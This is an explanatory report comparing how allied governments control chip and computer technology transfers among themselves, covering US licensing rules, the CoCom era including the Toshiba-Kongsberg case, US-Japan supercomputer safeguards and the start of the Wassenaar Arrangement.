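# How allied states control chip technology transfers to one another, compared with multilateral export regimes

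## What is transferred between allies, and how export controls apply to it

Export controls are laws that forbid people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence, called an export licence. Governments use them mainly to keep strategically useful technology from rivals, but they also apply them to trade with allies. In the chip industry they have to, because no country makes an advanced chip by itself. American firms lead in chip design, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany each supply other parts of the chain that are hard to replace. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross a border 70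 times or more before the product reaches its final buyer.

Allies transfer finished chips, chipmaking equipment and design software, among other things. Finished chips are easy to count at a border, but a customs officer cannot know where the buyer will send them next. Chipmaking equipment (the machines that print, etch, deposit, clean and inspect chips) is bulky and needs spare parts and servicing, so a supplier usually has some idea where its machines are. Design software, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits, is downloaded, but it often needs licence keys that expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, treats those keys the same way as the software. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations that define how far its authority reaches, a supplier may need an export licence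 to renew the key of a customer whom BIS has blacklisted since the original sale.

Process know-how, meaning the recipes, data and skills needed to manufacture chips, is the hardest of the four to control. "Technology is not science and it is not products," J. Fred Bucy, then president of Texas Instruments, wrote in 1977. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress (Casey, 2023), recalls that he meant the knowledge of how to design and make a thing. Such knowledge can leave without passing through customs when a visitor reads a plan, two engineers talk or someone gives hands-on training, according to *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from SLAC, an American physics laboratory. A supplier can refuse spare parts for a diverted machine, but it cannot take back a method that an engineer has learned, and files can be copied without removing the originals.

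Governments rely on companies to guard chip technology. In *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), BIS justified fairly light rules on foreign staff partly by noting that chip firms already protect their secrets, for example by vetting employees and limiting access. US controls do not cover published information or the results of research meant for publication.

### From the control list to the re-export

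The US has the most elaborate procedure of any ally. An exporter begins with the control list, the technical list of items that need a licence. Each entry has a code (3B001 covers a family of chipmaking machines) and gives the reasons for control, such as national security. BIS explains that the exporter reads these reasons alongside a chart of countries.

The amount of paperwork a sale involves also depends largely on which group BIS has put the destination country in. Group A:5 is for close partners, and Group D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Countries can change groups, as the United Arab Emirates did in July when BIS (2026) put it into Group A:5. That change opened a licence exception to the Emirati government and to approved companies, but advanced computing chips bound for the country still generally need a licence.

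The exporter then checks the customer and the purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and a sale to one of them needs a licence even where a sale to another buyer in the same country would not. The purpose can matter even for goods that are on no control list. According to CSIS, BIS has restricted such goods since October 2022 if they will help produce advanced chips in China.

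If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter either applies for one or uses a licence exception, which lets a listed item go to certain countries or users without an individual licence if conditions are met. Officials judge applications by a stated policy. For the chip and quantum-computing items that BIS listed in September 2024, the policy is to presume approval for partners in Group A:1, presume refusal for Groups D:1 and D:5, and decide all other applications case by case.

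Permission to receive an item does not include permission to pass it on. US-origin goods stay under US rules wherever they are. Sending them to a third country is a re-export, and changing their user or use within the same country is an in-country transfer. Either may need new permission. BIS can also inspect a buyer before granting a licence and look for the goods after delivery, though it says its officers abroad are to respect the host government's laws "to the extent possible".

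Two further devices extend this procedure beyond ordinary shipments.

A deemed export is the release of controlled knowledge to a foreign national inside the exporter's country. BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Similarly, a Japanese factory that shows controlled American know-how to a Korean employee makes a deemed re-export, unless one of several exemptions for regular staff applies.

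The foreign direct product rule brings under US licensing goods that Americans neither made nor shipped. Ordinarily a foreign-made product falls under US rules only if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. The foreign direct product rule has no such threshold. It applies, broadly, when two conditions hold:

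- The product results directly from American technology or software that BIS has specified, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment does.
- The product is going to a country, customer or use that BIS has named. In most versions the seller must also know this or have reason to know it.

A chip with no American parts can still fall under the US foreign direct product rule. In *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a compliance software vendor's guide for Japanese exporters, Hamamoto (2026) calls this the most common blind spot he sees among manufacturers. For some blacklisted customers, the rule applies regardless of the kind of product, and one published settlement, for $300 million, concerned hard disk drives. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to certain foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain even one US-origin chip. For this purpose, it counts any chip made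 with American machines as American, which by CSIS's reading covers effectively every chip in the world.

### An etching machine goes to Japan

Suppose an American company sells a dry-etching machine to a factory in Japan. The machine uses reactive gases to cut patterns into a silicon wafer, and the factory wants it to make gate-all-around transistors, a recent design in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The machine falls under entry 3B001, and since September 2024 BIS has required a licence to export this type of machine to any country, including Japan.

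So the seller needs American permission. It may already have it through a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which BIS created for countries that have put equivalent controls on the same item. The US Census Bureau, which handles export filings, lists Japan as a destination in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C70*. But BIS grants the exception item by item, so the official table must list Japan for this particular machine. If it doesn't, the seller has to apply for an individual licence and can expect to get one. Japanese export law does not apply yet because nothing is leaving Japan.

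The recipe is a separate export with its own entry, 3E905. BIS defines a process recipe as "a set of conditions and parameters for a particular process step", which in etching would include the gas mixture, pressure and timing. The entry does not cover chip layout files or design software, which fall under other entries or none. Emailing the recipe to Japan also needs a licence or an exception, and the seller must check the table a second time.

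Whether an engineer needs a licence to read the recipe at the American company depends on nationality. A visiting Japanese engineer does not need one, because for this entry BIS requires deemed-export licences only for nationals of countries in Groups D:1 and D:5. A Chinese engineer does, unless the company already employed them when the rule took effect on 6 September 2024. In that case a general licence applies, and the company reports to BIS each year. For knowledge of how to build the etching machine itself, BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for every nationality, on the grounds that American firms depend on foreign experts.

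Some years later the factory may want to sell the machine, or simply to sell the chips that it makes.

| What the factory does | American permission | Japanese permission |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the machine to another factory in Japan | The new user must fit the terms of the original licence or exception | No export licence, since the machine stays in Japan |
| Sells it to a factory in Germany | A re-export licence, or the exception if the table pairs Germany with this machine | An export licence, if Japan's control list covers the model |
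| Sells it to a factory in China | A re-export licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | An export licence, if Japan's control list covers the model |
| Keeps it and sells chips to a company tied to Huawei | Possibly a licence, under the foreign direct product rule | Depends on the chip and its use |

In July 2023, Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list for all destinations. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry decides on the licences. If Japan and the United States both require a licence, the factory needs both, and BIS says that complying with one country's law does not excuse anyone from the other's. The factory still has the recipe on file after it sells the machine. Giving the recipe to the Chinese buyer would be another re-export, and much harder to notice than the shipment of the machine.

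The United States would have had less authority over the sale to China if the machine had been made in Japan. BIS exempts 33 countries, including Japan, from the version of its foreign direct product rule that covers equipment. Hamamoto warns that the exemption depends on where the shipment starts and where the company has its headquarters, so a sale through a subsidiary in Southeast Asia could lose the exemption.

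### Why allies do not simply trust each other

The most obvious reason is diversion, which occurs when someone passes an item to a user or country it was not licensed for. Casey points out that even a country with no foreign competitors for a product needs its partners' help to stop unauthorised re-exports. According to CSIS, before the US rules of October 2022, Chinese firms were getting controlled American equipment and spare parts without a licence through partner companies in other countries.

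A related worry is that someone with only a finished chip could steal its design. In 2024 BIS added certain scanning electron microscopes to the control list because a specialist can use them to do this.

Allies are also competitors. One stated purpose of South Korea's law on "industrial technology", which is separate from its export controls, is the competitiveness of Korean industry. Firms need approval under this law to transfer much of their chip know-how abroad, and that can include transfers to allies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the American chip industry's trade body, reports that the South Korean government has used the law many times to stop transfers to mainland China even where there was no direct military link. Controls can also shift business to an ally's firms. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that strict American rules on space technology had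 encouraged other nations, many of them allies, to build rival industries, though some analysts dispute this.

Allied laws also differ, so a Chinese company might lawfully receive from one country a machine that the United States would never license to it. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in January 2022 that most partner countries required licences for items on internationally agreed lists but almost never for other items. The association had an interest in stressing this gap, because its members are at a disadvantage when foreign rivals face looser rules. Japan and the Netherlands have since listed chipmaking machines on their own authority, but much of the gap remains. CSIS finds that no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, that the European Union has to use sanctions law to restrict a named company, and that Japan's list of restricted users covers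 only weapons of mass destruction and certain military purposes. It adds that most allies could list more chip technology under their existing laws. This suggests that missing legal powers explain only part of the difference, and that much of the rest comes from allies' reluctance to use the powers they have.

### Three ways to coordinate

Governments try to narrow these differences by agreeing on what to control. Casey, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, sorts their efforts into three types.

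Open regimes are standing groups with published rules. Any state that accepts the conditions may ask to join, and members admit newcomers by consensus. The group does not formally aim its controls at any country. Of the four such regimes, the one that matters for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Casey reserves the word "multilateral" for open regimes.

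Restricted institutions have regular meetings and procedures, but their members choose whom to admit and may openly target particular states. The model is CoCom, the Cold War committee in which most NATO members, Japan and Australia coordinated controls on the communist countries. Specialists now call this arrangement "plurilateral", which can confuse newcomers because CoCom's full name was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls.

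In an ad hoc deal, a few governments negotiate over a specific problem and each then changes its own rules, without creating an institution. The United States and Japan did this for supercomputers from 1984, while both were still in CoCom, and the talks with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking machines were also ad hoc. The three types can operate at the same time, and a government that cannot get what it wants through one will often try another.

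None of the three has ever rested on a legally binding international commitment. Members of a regime or a deal can agree on what they intend to control, but each state still issues or refuses licences under its own law. For example, Japan's 2023 listing binds companies that export etching machines from Japan, but no treaty obliges Japan to keep it.

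## Joint licence review and safeguards in the Cold War, 1949 to 1994

CoCom lasted 44 years without a treaty, and its members may never have signed anything. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, thought they had most likely made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they could all accept. Members recorded later agreements on procedure in footnotes to the control lists, according to Raanan's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991).

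Britain and France, alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, led the early negotiations, and the committee, known as CoCom, began work in January 1950. It had 15 members by 1953 and 17 in its last years, after Spain and Australia had joined. In 1953 Washington revealed that CoCom existed, because critics in Congress believed that the allies were doing nothing, but almost everything else about it stayed secret. The secrecy made it easier for European governments that expected attacks from the left at home to take part. West German officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, since France would refuse to acknowledge it in public and parliaments would have to debate the embargo.

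At first the United States could also press its allies with money. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. No president ever carried out the threat. By mid-1955 the White House had waived it eight times, for shipments worth $17.6 million, according to the CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a confidential staff study for the US government. By then Western Europe's trade with the East was larger than American aid, yet the members kept CoCom going for almost forty more years. According to Casey, they benefited in a way that did not depend on aid, because each government learned what the others were refusing to sell and so had less reason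 to fear that a neighbour was secretly taking its customers.

### The lists

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which grew and shrank with Cold War tensions. By OTA's figures, it had 86 entries in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in 1976. Chip technology came to matter more in the 1980s. At the review that ended in 1985, members added certain chipmaking equipment and endorsed work on controlling know-how that leaves a country without a physical shipment.

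The committee never published its lists, but each member had to write them into its own law. Several members published their national lists, so outsiders could work out most of the committee's lists by comparing these.

Adding an item to the list, removing one or adjusting its technical limits took unanimous agreement. Governments sent in proposals four months before a review, others replied with counterproposals, and delegates then went through the entries in two rounds. Raanan mentions one concession to those who wanted a shorter list, under which a proposal to remove an item passed automatically if Western firms had used it commercially for at least five years and nobody made a counterproposal.

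Some sales of items on the industrial list did not have to go before the committee. Notes in the list left decisions on the least sensitive items to the exporter's own government, an arrangement CoCom called "national discretion". For a middle group, members had agreed in advance to look favourably on sales that met certain conditions. The most advanced items fell under a general embargo, and a country that wanted to sell one to the bloc had to ask for a "general exception".

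### One objection was enough

A Dutch company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a factory in Poland, for example, first applied to the Dutch government. If that government supported the sale, it sent the request to Paris, where delegates met every week to consider such cases. Each member had its own experts examine the machine, the buyer, the stated purpose and whether Poland could get something similar elsewhere. Members had 18 days to answer. If they needed longer, the case went back on the agenda two weeks later, and after that the Dutch government could allow further extensions of one week each. The sale could go ahead only if every member agreed.

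Every member could veto the others' most sensitive exports, and Casey notes that the United States submitted the most requests and used the veto most often. In 1977 governments submitted 1,087 requests, 419 of them American. The committee refused 31, and the United States had objected in 30 of those cases. In 1976 the committee refused 36 requests, none of them American.

Many in Europe concluded that Washington was holding back its competitors. French officials complained to OTA of general hypocrisy in the committee, where a country might block a sale until its own industry had caught up and then change its mind. OTA attributed the large number of American requests to the trade in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the value of the exceptions that CoCom approved in 1977. American firms were the preferred or only supplier of many of them. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study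 by the National Academies, which advise the US government, reported that its panel had looked for signs that the United States had abused the process for commercial gain and had found none in Europe or Asia.

Delays harmed relations at least as much as the refusals did. The United States broke the 18-day rule more often than any other member because several departments had to clear each case. Congressional auditors reviewed 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American export control officials did not know the deadlines existed. The American delegates in Paris often could not explain the delays to their colleagues.

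The refusal rate, which was below 3 per cent in 1977, is an incomplete measure of the veto's effect because it leaves out the sales that governments never submitted. Some governments decided that a doubtful case did not need review. Others settled it privately at a high political level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. Nobody could enforce the agreement in court, and a government could declare a "national interest exception" and sell despite a refusal. A State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

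Members also interpreted the same list differently, which was a bigger problem. American businessmen often cited a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland. OTA thought the sale had probably already helped the Soviet Union make chips and could not have taken place under American controls. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. This ended the argument over individual Soviet applications but did not affect sales that a government believed it could approve by itself.

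### Import certificates and delivery verification

An embargo on the Soviet bloc could fail if goods went first to a friendly country and then east. Members therefore required licences for most trade with each other too, and from early 1951 they used a shared set of documents to follow the goods. The National Academies' *Glossary* and the 1955 staff study describe the procedure in much the same way. If a British firm was selling a controlled machine to a factory in West Germany, it went like this:

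1. The German factory told its own government what it was importing, and promised not to re-export it except as German export rules allowed.
2. The German government certified that the factory had made this promise. The certified document was the import certificate.
3. The British firm attached the certificate to its application for an export licence, and British officials used it to judge whether the sale was genuine.
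4. After the machine arrived, the German government issued a delivery verification, confirming that the goods had reached the buyer and were now under German export control.

Illegal traders soon began to forge import certificates. Governments responded by sending copies directly to each other instead of relying on the importer's copy, and the CFEP Drafting Group believed that this and other improvements had largely stopped the forgery. The procedure also did not cover goods that passed through a port without being imported, so in January 1955 members added a transit certificate. If embargoed goods from another member were on their way to the bloc without this certificate, a member was supposed to stop them. Several members interpreted this duty more narrowly than Washington had expected. The staff study cites an estimate that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper had reached the bloc in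 one year despite the controls.

The factory in this example made its promise to the German government. Once the machine was in Germany, Britain relied on German officials to decide whether it could leave and to notice if it did. Most members thought allies should treat each other this way, but the United States disagreed and applied its re-export rules to many American goods even in other CoCom countries. The only plausible reason the 1987 National Academies panel could think of was that Washington did not trust its partners' controls. The panel doubted that requiring this extra American permission achieved much, because foreign companies in CoCom countries often ignored the requirement. It also argued that American officials were unlikely to deter a bad sale from a distance if the host government could not do so directly.

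Sharing information about suspects might have helped more, but members did little of it. In June 1951 they set up a procedure for discussing diversion cases, but they rarely used it in its first four years, partly out of apathy and partly because the United States itself withheld some cases. They never accepted a common watch list of suspect companies.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker in the Toshiba group, agreed in April 1981 to sell four computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB. The sale involved no forged certificate and no third country. *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, from King's College London, puts the price at $17.4 million. The machines were two storeys high and could cut along nine axes at once to shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make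 a submarine quieter and harder to find.

Japan needed a general exception to sell such machines to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which handled export licences, that it was selling a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict, for use in a civilian plant. According to *Export Control Violation Case Studies*, a guide for exporters by the Japanese company Timewell, Toshiba Machine described the nine-axis machines as two-axis ones, and MITI certified that they needed no approval. The sale therefore never came before CoCom in Paris, where other members could have vetoed it.

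The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik supplied the computer equipment that controlled the machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg employees restored them to the higher, illegal standard when they reached Leningrad in 1983. The next year Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller milling machines for $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg. It called them drilling machines, and MITI allowed their export as well. Two Japanese trading companies, Wako Koeki and C. Itoh, helped with both deals. Wako Koeki knew about the deception, but C. Itoh apparently did not.

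The sales came to light because a former Wako employee named Kumagai wrote to CoCom, in December 1985 according to Timewell. MITI put the allegation to the companies, they denied it, and The Christian Science Monitor found that the ministry simply accepted their word. Confirming the allegation would in effect have required officials to admit that they had approved the machines by mistake, and they had no independent inspection to check the companies' answers against. The ministry could have asked the Norwegians what control equipment Kongsberg had supplied, but none of the published accounts mentions such a request.

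American officials later raised the matter with Tokyo, using a paper prepared by the CIA. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an intelligence officer recalls that Tokyo denied any wrongdoing by the parent company and that many in the Reagan administration wanted to believe the denial. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine in May 1987. A New York law firm that Toshiba hired to investigate then found that staff had disguised the machines, silenced whistleblowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. In March 1988, a court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

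Japan changed its export law so that MITI would consult the Foreign Ministry on cases that affected national security, and it promised the police and the defence agency a larger role. In practice, MITI still decided which cases to show them. Norway also tightened its law. In Washington, several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras, and in 1988 Congress passed sanctions against the firms involved and penalties for future offenders. The United States was penalising breaches of Japanese and Norwegian law because CoCom had no penalties of its own.

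Kumagai, who admitted his part in the deal, told The Christian Science Monitor that many other Japanese and Western companies had also ignored CoCom's rules, and that this case was unusual only in its seriousness. He had an obvious motive to say so, but some Toshiba employees gave investigators the same excuse, and businessmen in several countries had made similar accusations to OTA eight years earlier.

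### A common standard in exchange for trade without licences

The Toshiba affair made it hard to keep assuming that each member's controls were good enough. At the time, many members also wanted less paperwork for trade among themselves. The 1987 panel had proposed a "community of common controls" to address both problems. Members would apply equally strict controls to exports outside the group, then remove most controls on trade within it. For example, a German factory could buy a British machine without a licence if Germany controlled exports outside the group as strictly as Britain did.

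In January 1988, CoCom set up a working group on a "common standard level of effective protection". The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes its work. The group drew up the elements of an effective licensing and enforcement system, and CoCom's executive committee approved them. Every member then had to submit an assessment of its own system against these elements, and the group summarised where members needed to improve. In June 1990, all members agreed to comply fully by April 1991.

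Members insisted that their controls had to be equally effective but did not have to be identical. This was sensible because their legal systems differed so much, but it made the standard hard to apply. An inspector can check whether a country issues import certificates, but it is a matter of opinion whether its customs service is as effective as a neighbour's. The National Academies panel remarked that this made it difficult to identify specific faults in any member's system.

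CoCom asked for something more concrete from countries outside the group, such as Switzerland and Singapore, that wanted easier access to Western technology. It had five requirements for them:

- acceptable import certificates and delivery verifications
- control over re-exports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries
- control over exports of listed goods that the country made itself
- cooperation with checks before a licence and after a shipment
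- cooperation in enforcement, including the policing of free-trade zones and goods in transit

The United States rewarded these countries in stages as they met the requirements. By 1990 Switzerland and Finland had received every American licensing benefit except the newest, which was for trade within CoCom. Other CoCom members had little to offer in return for cooperation, because most rarely restricted sales of listed industrial goods to friendly countries.

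A second working group dealt with trade among the members. The first proposals called for governments to exchange several copies of each customs document and register exporters and importers. Members eventually chose a scheme from the United States and Canada, which already traded most controlled goods with each other without individual licences. Buyers and sellers would keep records and take some responsibility for the goods, with little government involvement.

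CoCom members could not agree on which goods could be exported without a licence, or to which destinations. All accepted in principle that some items should still need licences until every member met the common standard. The United States wanted a limited list of such items, and some members wanted a common list, but most preferred to keep their own lists and choose their own licence-free destinations. In June 1990 Washington published a draft general licence that would have covered nearly all controlled exports to CoCom countries, but it was still a draft that December. US law also required the president to certify partners with adequate controls, after which American exporters would have needed few licences to sell to them. By the time of the 1991 study, no president had certified any partner.

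The United States was understandably cautious so soon after the Toshiba case, but it was asking its allies for better enforcement while keeping the re-export rules they disliked most. When the panel's delegation toured Europe in the spring of 1990, nearly everyone it met believed their own country was already doing an adequate job.

### Supercomputers

The United States and Japan controlled exports of the most powerful computers through a separate bilateral arrangement. The American company Cray Research had started selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Japanese firms could build them by the early 1980s. Because only these two countries made supercomputers, their governments could control the whole supply. In 1984 they negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" for sales to other countries (Johnston, 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). At first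 the plan consisted of informal guidelines and case-by-case talks between officials and manufacturers.

Johnston thinks that this worked until the mid or late 1980s, largely because supercomputers were difficult to acquire secretly. They were enormous, manufacturers built very few of them, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help to keep them running. American companies complained even then that Tokyo enforced the guidelines less strictly and let Japanese firms sell in markets that were closed to American ones.

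The two governments revised the arrangement in June 1991. It now covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a standard measure of speed. Exporters would get simpler procedures for sales to most friendly countries. The White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* that the two governments would consult each other before each sale to a country that raised security or proliferation concerns, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He did not mention a veto, but each government would hear about the other's sale in advance and have a chance to object. This gave them more say than they had over sales that CoCom left to national discretion. Both hoped that European countries with young supercomputer industries would join.

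The buyer had to accept conditions too. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* listed the main ones: security staff would watch the computer constantly, somebody would inspect its programs and audit its use, and there would be limits on who could use it and what they could run. The United States set out such conditions in a document called a Security Safeguard Plan, which the buyer signed as a condition of the licence. The wording changed over the years. The standard version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* dates from after a rule change in 2006, but it contains all the conditions on the 1991 list. Under this version:

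1. The buyer certifies that it will follow the plan, and uses the computer only for activities that BIS has approved.
2. It does no work on nuclear explosives, on missiles or drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or on plants for chemical or biological weapons. It does not use the computer for nuclear fuel or heavy water plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or for national security work that the exporting country's government has not authorised.
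3. It gets written permission from BIS before re-exporting the computer or passing it to someone else in the same country.
4. It also needs permission to upgrade the computer or combine it with others in a way that makes it faster.
5. It keeps the computer in a secure building and protects it against theft and intruders at all times.
6. It runs software that admits only authorised users, detects attempts to break in, limits usage and keeps a log.
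7. Its security staff arrange round-the-clock monitoring. They inspect programs where necessary and delete any that break the licence conditions, check the logs and keep them for at least two years, approve users, and look after the backups. They also control the passwords, which they change often and at unpredictable times.
8. It gives no access to nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria without American permission. Commercial buyers have a lighter duty, which is only to stop these people from programming the machine.
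9. It allows nobody to use the computer remotely unless BIS has agreed. "Use" here means creating, loading or running a program. Looking up stored data does not count, nor does entering a bank transaction into an approved program.
10. It reports any security breach, or suspected breach, to the exporter immediately.
11. It cooperates with inquiries by the US government or the exporter after delivery, and can produce two years of usage records on request.
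12. It lets American officials inspect the site at short notice, analyse any program on the machine, read the logs and check who the users are.

The plan ends with a second certification, which extends the promises to any remote users. Most commercial buyers had to sign only a certification, and BIS kept the other conditions for cases it was more concerned about.

These conditions went much further than the import certificate procedure, under which the foreign government monitored the goods. The buyer now had to monitor them, and American officials could inspect. The United States has put comparable conditions on AI chips sold to partner countries since 2024. In 1990 British officials told the National Academies delegation that they opposed such checks on technology sold to Eastern Europe, because somebody would have to keep checking for as long as the equipment lasted. They also expected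 any such scheme to extend American authority further into other countries. Their comments appear in an appendix to the 1991 National Academies study.

### How faster computers overtook the limits

The threshold of 195 MTOPS was out of date within two years. By 1993 it covered the powerful desktop workstations used by engineers, and manufacturers were losing sales of products that nobody considered supercomputers. Governments kept raising the limit. The first two rows of the table use an older unit, millions of floating-point operations per second (MFLOPS), so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

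| Year | Threshold | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 160 MFLOPS | The definition of a supercomputer in a US trade law |
| 1990 | 100, 150 or 300 MFLOPS | US safeguards, depending on the country |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | The arrangement with Japan |
| 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | The new US definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | A lower US limit, after arms control officials objected |
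| 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones | US licences for Russia, China and similar destinations |
| 1995 | 10,000 MTOPS | US licences for a middle group, including South America |

In October 1995 the Clinton administration also decided to lift the licence requirement for computers of any speed going to close allies.

Because the thresholds were part of an agreement with Japan, the United States did not feel free to raise them alone. The agreed threshold was 1,500 MTOPS in late 1995, already low for the time, and American companies accused Japan of delaying a new agreement to protect its own manufacturers. The two governments settled the matter that December, but officials would not say how, according to *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (Odessey, 1995), a report by the US government's information agency. Even an agreement between two governments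 therefore had some of the difficulty of CoCom's lists, where removing an item required every member's consent.

Even under the higher limits, a buyer could get the power of a supercomputer by linking ordinary processors together. The new rules also relied on exporters to judge whether a customer was civilian. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that his ministry had acquired several American computers for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70. The press reported their capability as about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military users in Russia. The seller, Silicon Graphics, had not applied for a licence. It said that Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science and that it had not recognised the laboratory under its official name. Johnston reports that a US Commerce Department directory listed that name as a nuclear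 weapons design facility.

Refusing a sale could also have drawbacks. In 1990 Cray asked to sell a supercomputer to India. The American review dragged on, India built its own machine, and the deal fell through in 1993. Manufacturers said that Washington had created a competitor. Supporters of strict controls replied that the delay had slowed India's secret work on nuclear weapons, and that India would not have had to build a supercomputer if it could have bought one elsewhere. Johnston does not settle the dispute, and doing so would probably require knowing what the Indian programme would have done with the Cray.

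### How well CoCom worked

The National Academies panel of 1987 called CoCom a "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" instrument and thought the United States could rely on it far more than a few years earlier. Its main reasons were that members had updated the control list and that most were committed to observing it in direct trade with the Soviet bloc. But the panel reached this verdict before the Toshiba sales became public. MITI had believed it was observing the list when it allowed those machines to be exported.

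Much of the panel's evidence of uneven enforcement came from interviews. Some of it was a widespread belief that, when a product was close to the technical limit, an American company would apply for a licence or turn the order down, while a foreign competitor was more likely to ship it. The panel had firmer evidence about procedure. Few CoCom members investigated customers in friendly countries before granting a licence or checked on the goods afterwards. Few had anything like the American list of people and firms that had lost the right to export. Members asked for import certificates from only a handful of countries outside CoCom. The panel concluded that surveillance of exports to such countries was the weakest link in the system.

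The panel put some of the blame on the list, which many members considered too long to enforce. The consensus rule made this worse because one objection was enough to keep an item on the list. Governments that no longer believed in a control could leave it in their regulations and stop enforcing it. The panel wanted to keep requiring unanimity for adding items but not for removing them. When its successors asked British officials about the rule three years later, the officials defended it because they thought only consensus kept competition between members fair. A French official supported consensus for drawing up a new list but doubted that CoCom could really change while one country could block the other sixteen.

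Enforcement was still uneven in 1991. British officials suspected that other members were letting controlled technology go to third countries too easily. The National Academies found that the United States was still the only member to require its own permission for re-exports from a CoCom country. The Academies considered this requirement a serious disadvantage for American business, and allies saw it as an insult. One British trade group said some firms avoided American partners because they feared Washington would change the rules.

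The embargo may still have worked. Soviet computers were years behind Western ones at the end of the Cold War, though export controls were only one possible cause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* attributes much of CoCom's success to the Soviet Union and China choosing to trade little with the West. This left fewer sales to monitor and fewer Western companies that depended on them. CoCom reviewed applications one at a time and could handle about a thousand a year, though it was often late. It would have had much more difficulty if an adversary had also been one of its members' largest customers.

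As the Soviet threat faded, members lost interest in keeping the embargo. They cut the industrial list heavily in 1990 and began to replace it with a shorter "core list". CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its members agreed to keep the existing controls until they had set up a successor, but each government now made its own licensing decisions. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, followed in 1996.

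## The Wassenaar Arrangement from 1996 to 2021

In November 1993, CoCom's 17 members decided to close it and create a broader regime. They brought in six countries that had cooperated with CoCom from outside, including Sweden and Switzerland. In September 1995 they also admitted Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, former targets of CoCom's controls, to the negotiations. A founding meeting in Vienna in April 1996 broke off without full agreement. It resumed in July, when 33 states approved the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town that had hosted several rounds of the talks.

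The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), a collection of its founding texts and guidelines, lists 41 members as of January 2015. India joined later, bringing the total to 42. Neither China nor Taiwan is a member, despite Taiwan's importance to the chip industry.

### Each government decides on its own licences

Wassenaar's members promised in a short, non-binding text, the Initial Elements, to control everything on the agreed lists and to tell each other about some of their licensing decisions. The decisions remain "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". If a Dutch company had asked in 1998 to sell a listed computer to a Chinese factory, the Dutch government would have decided alone, whereas under CoCom any other member could have vetoed the sale.

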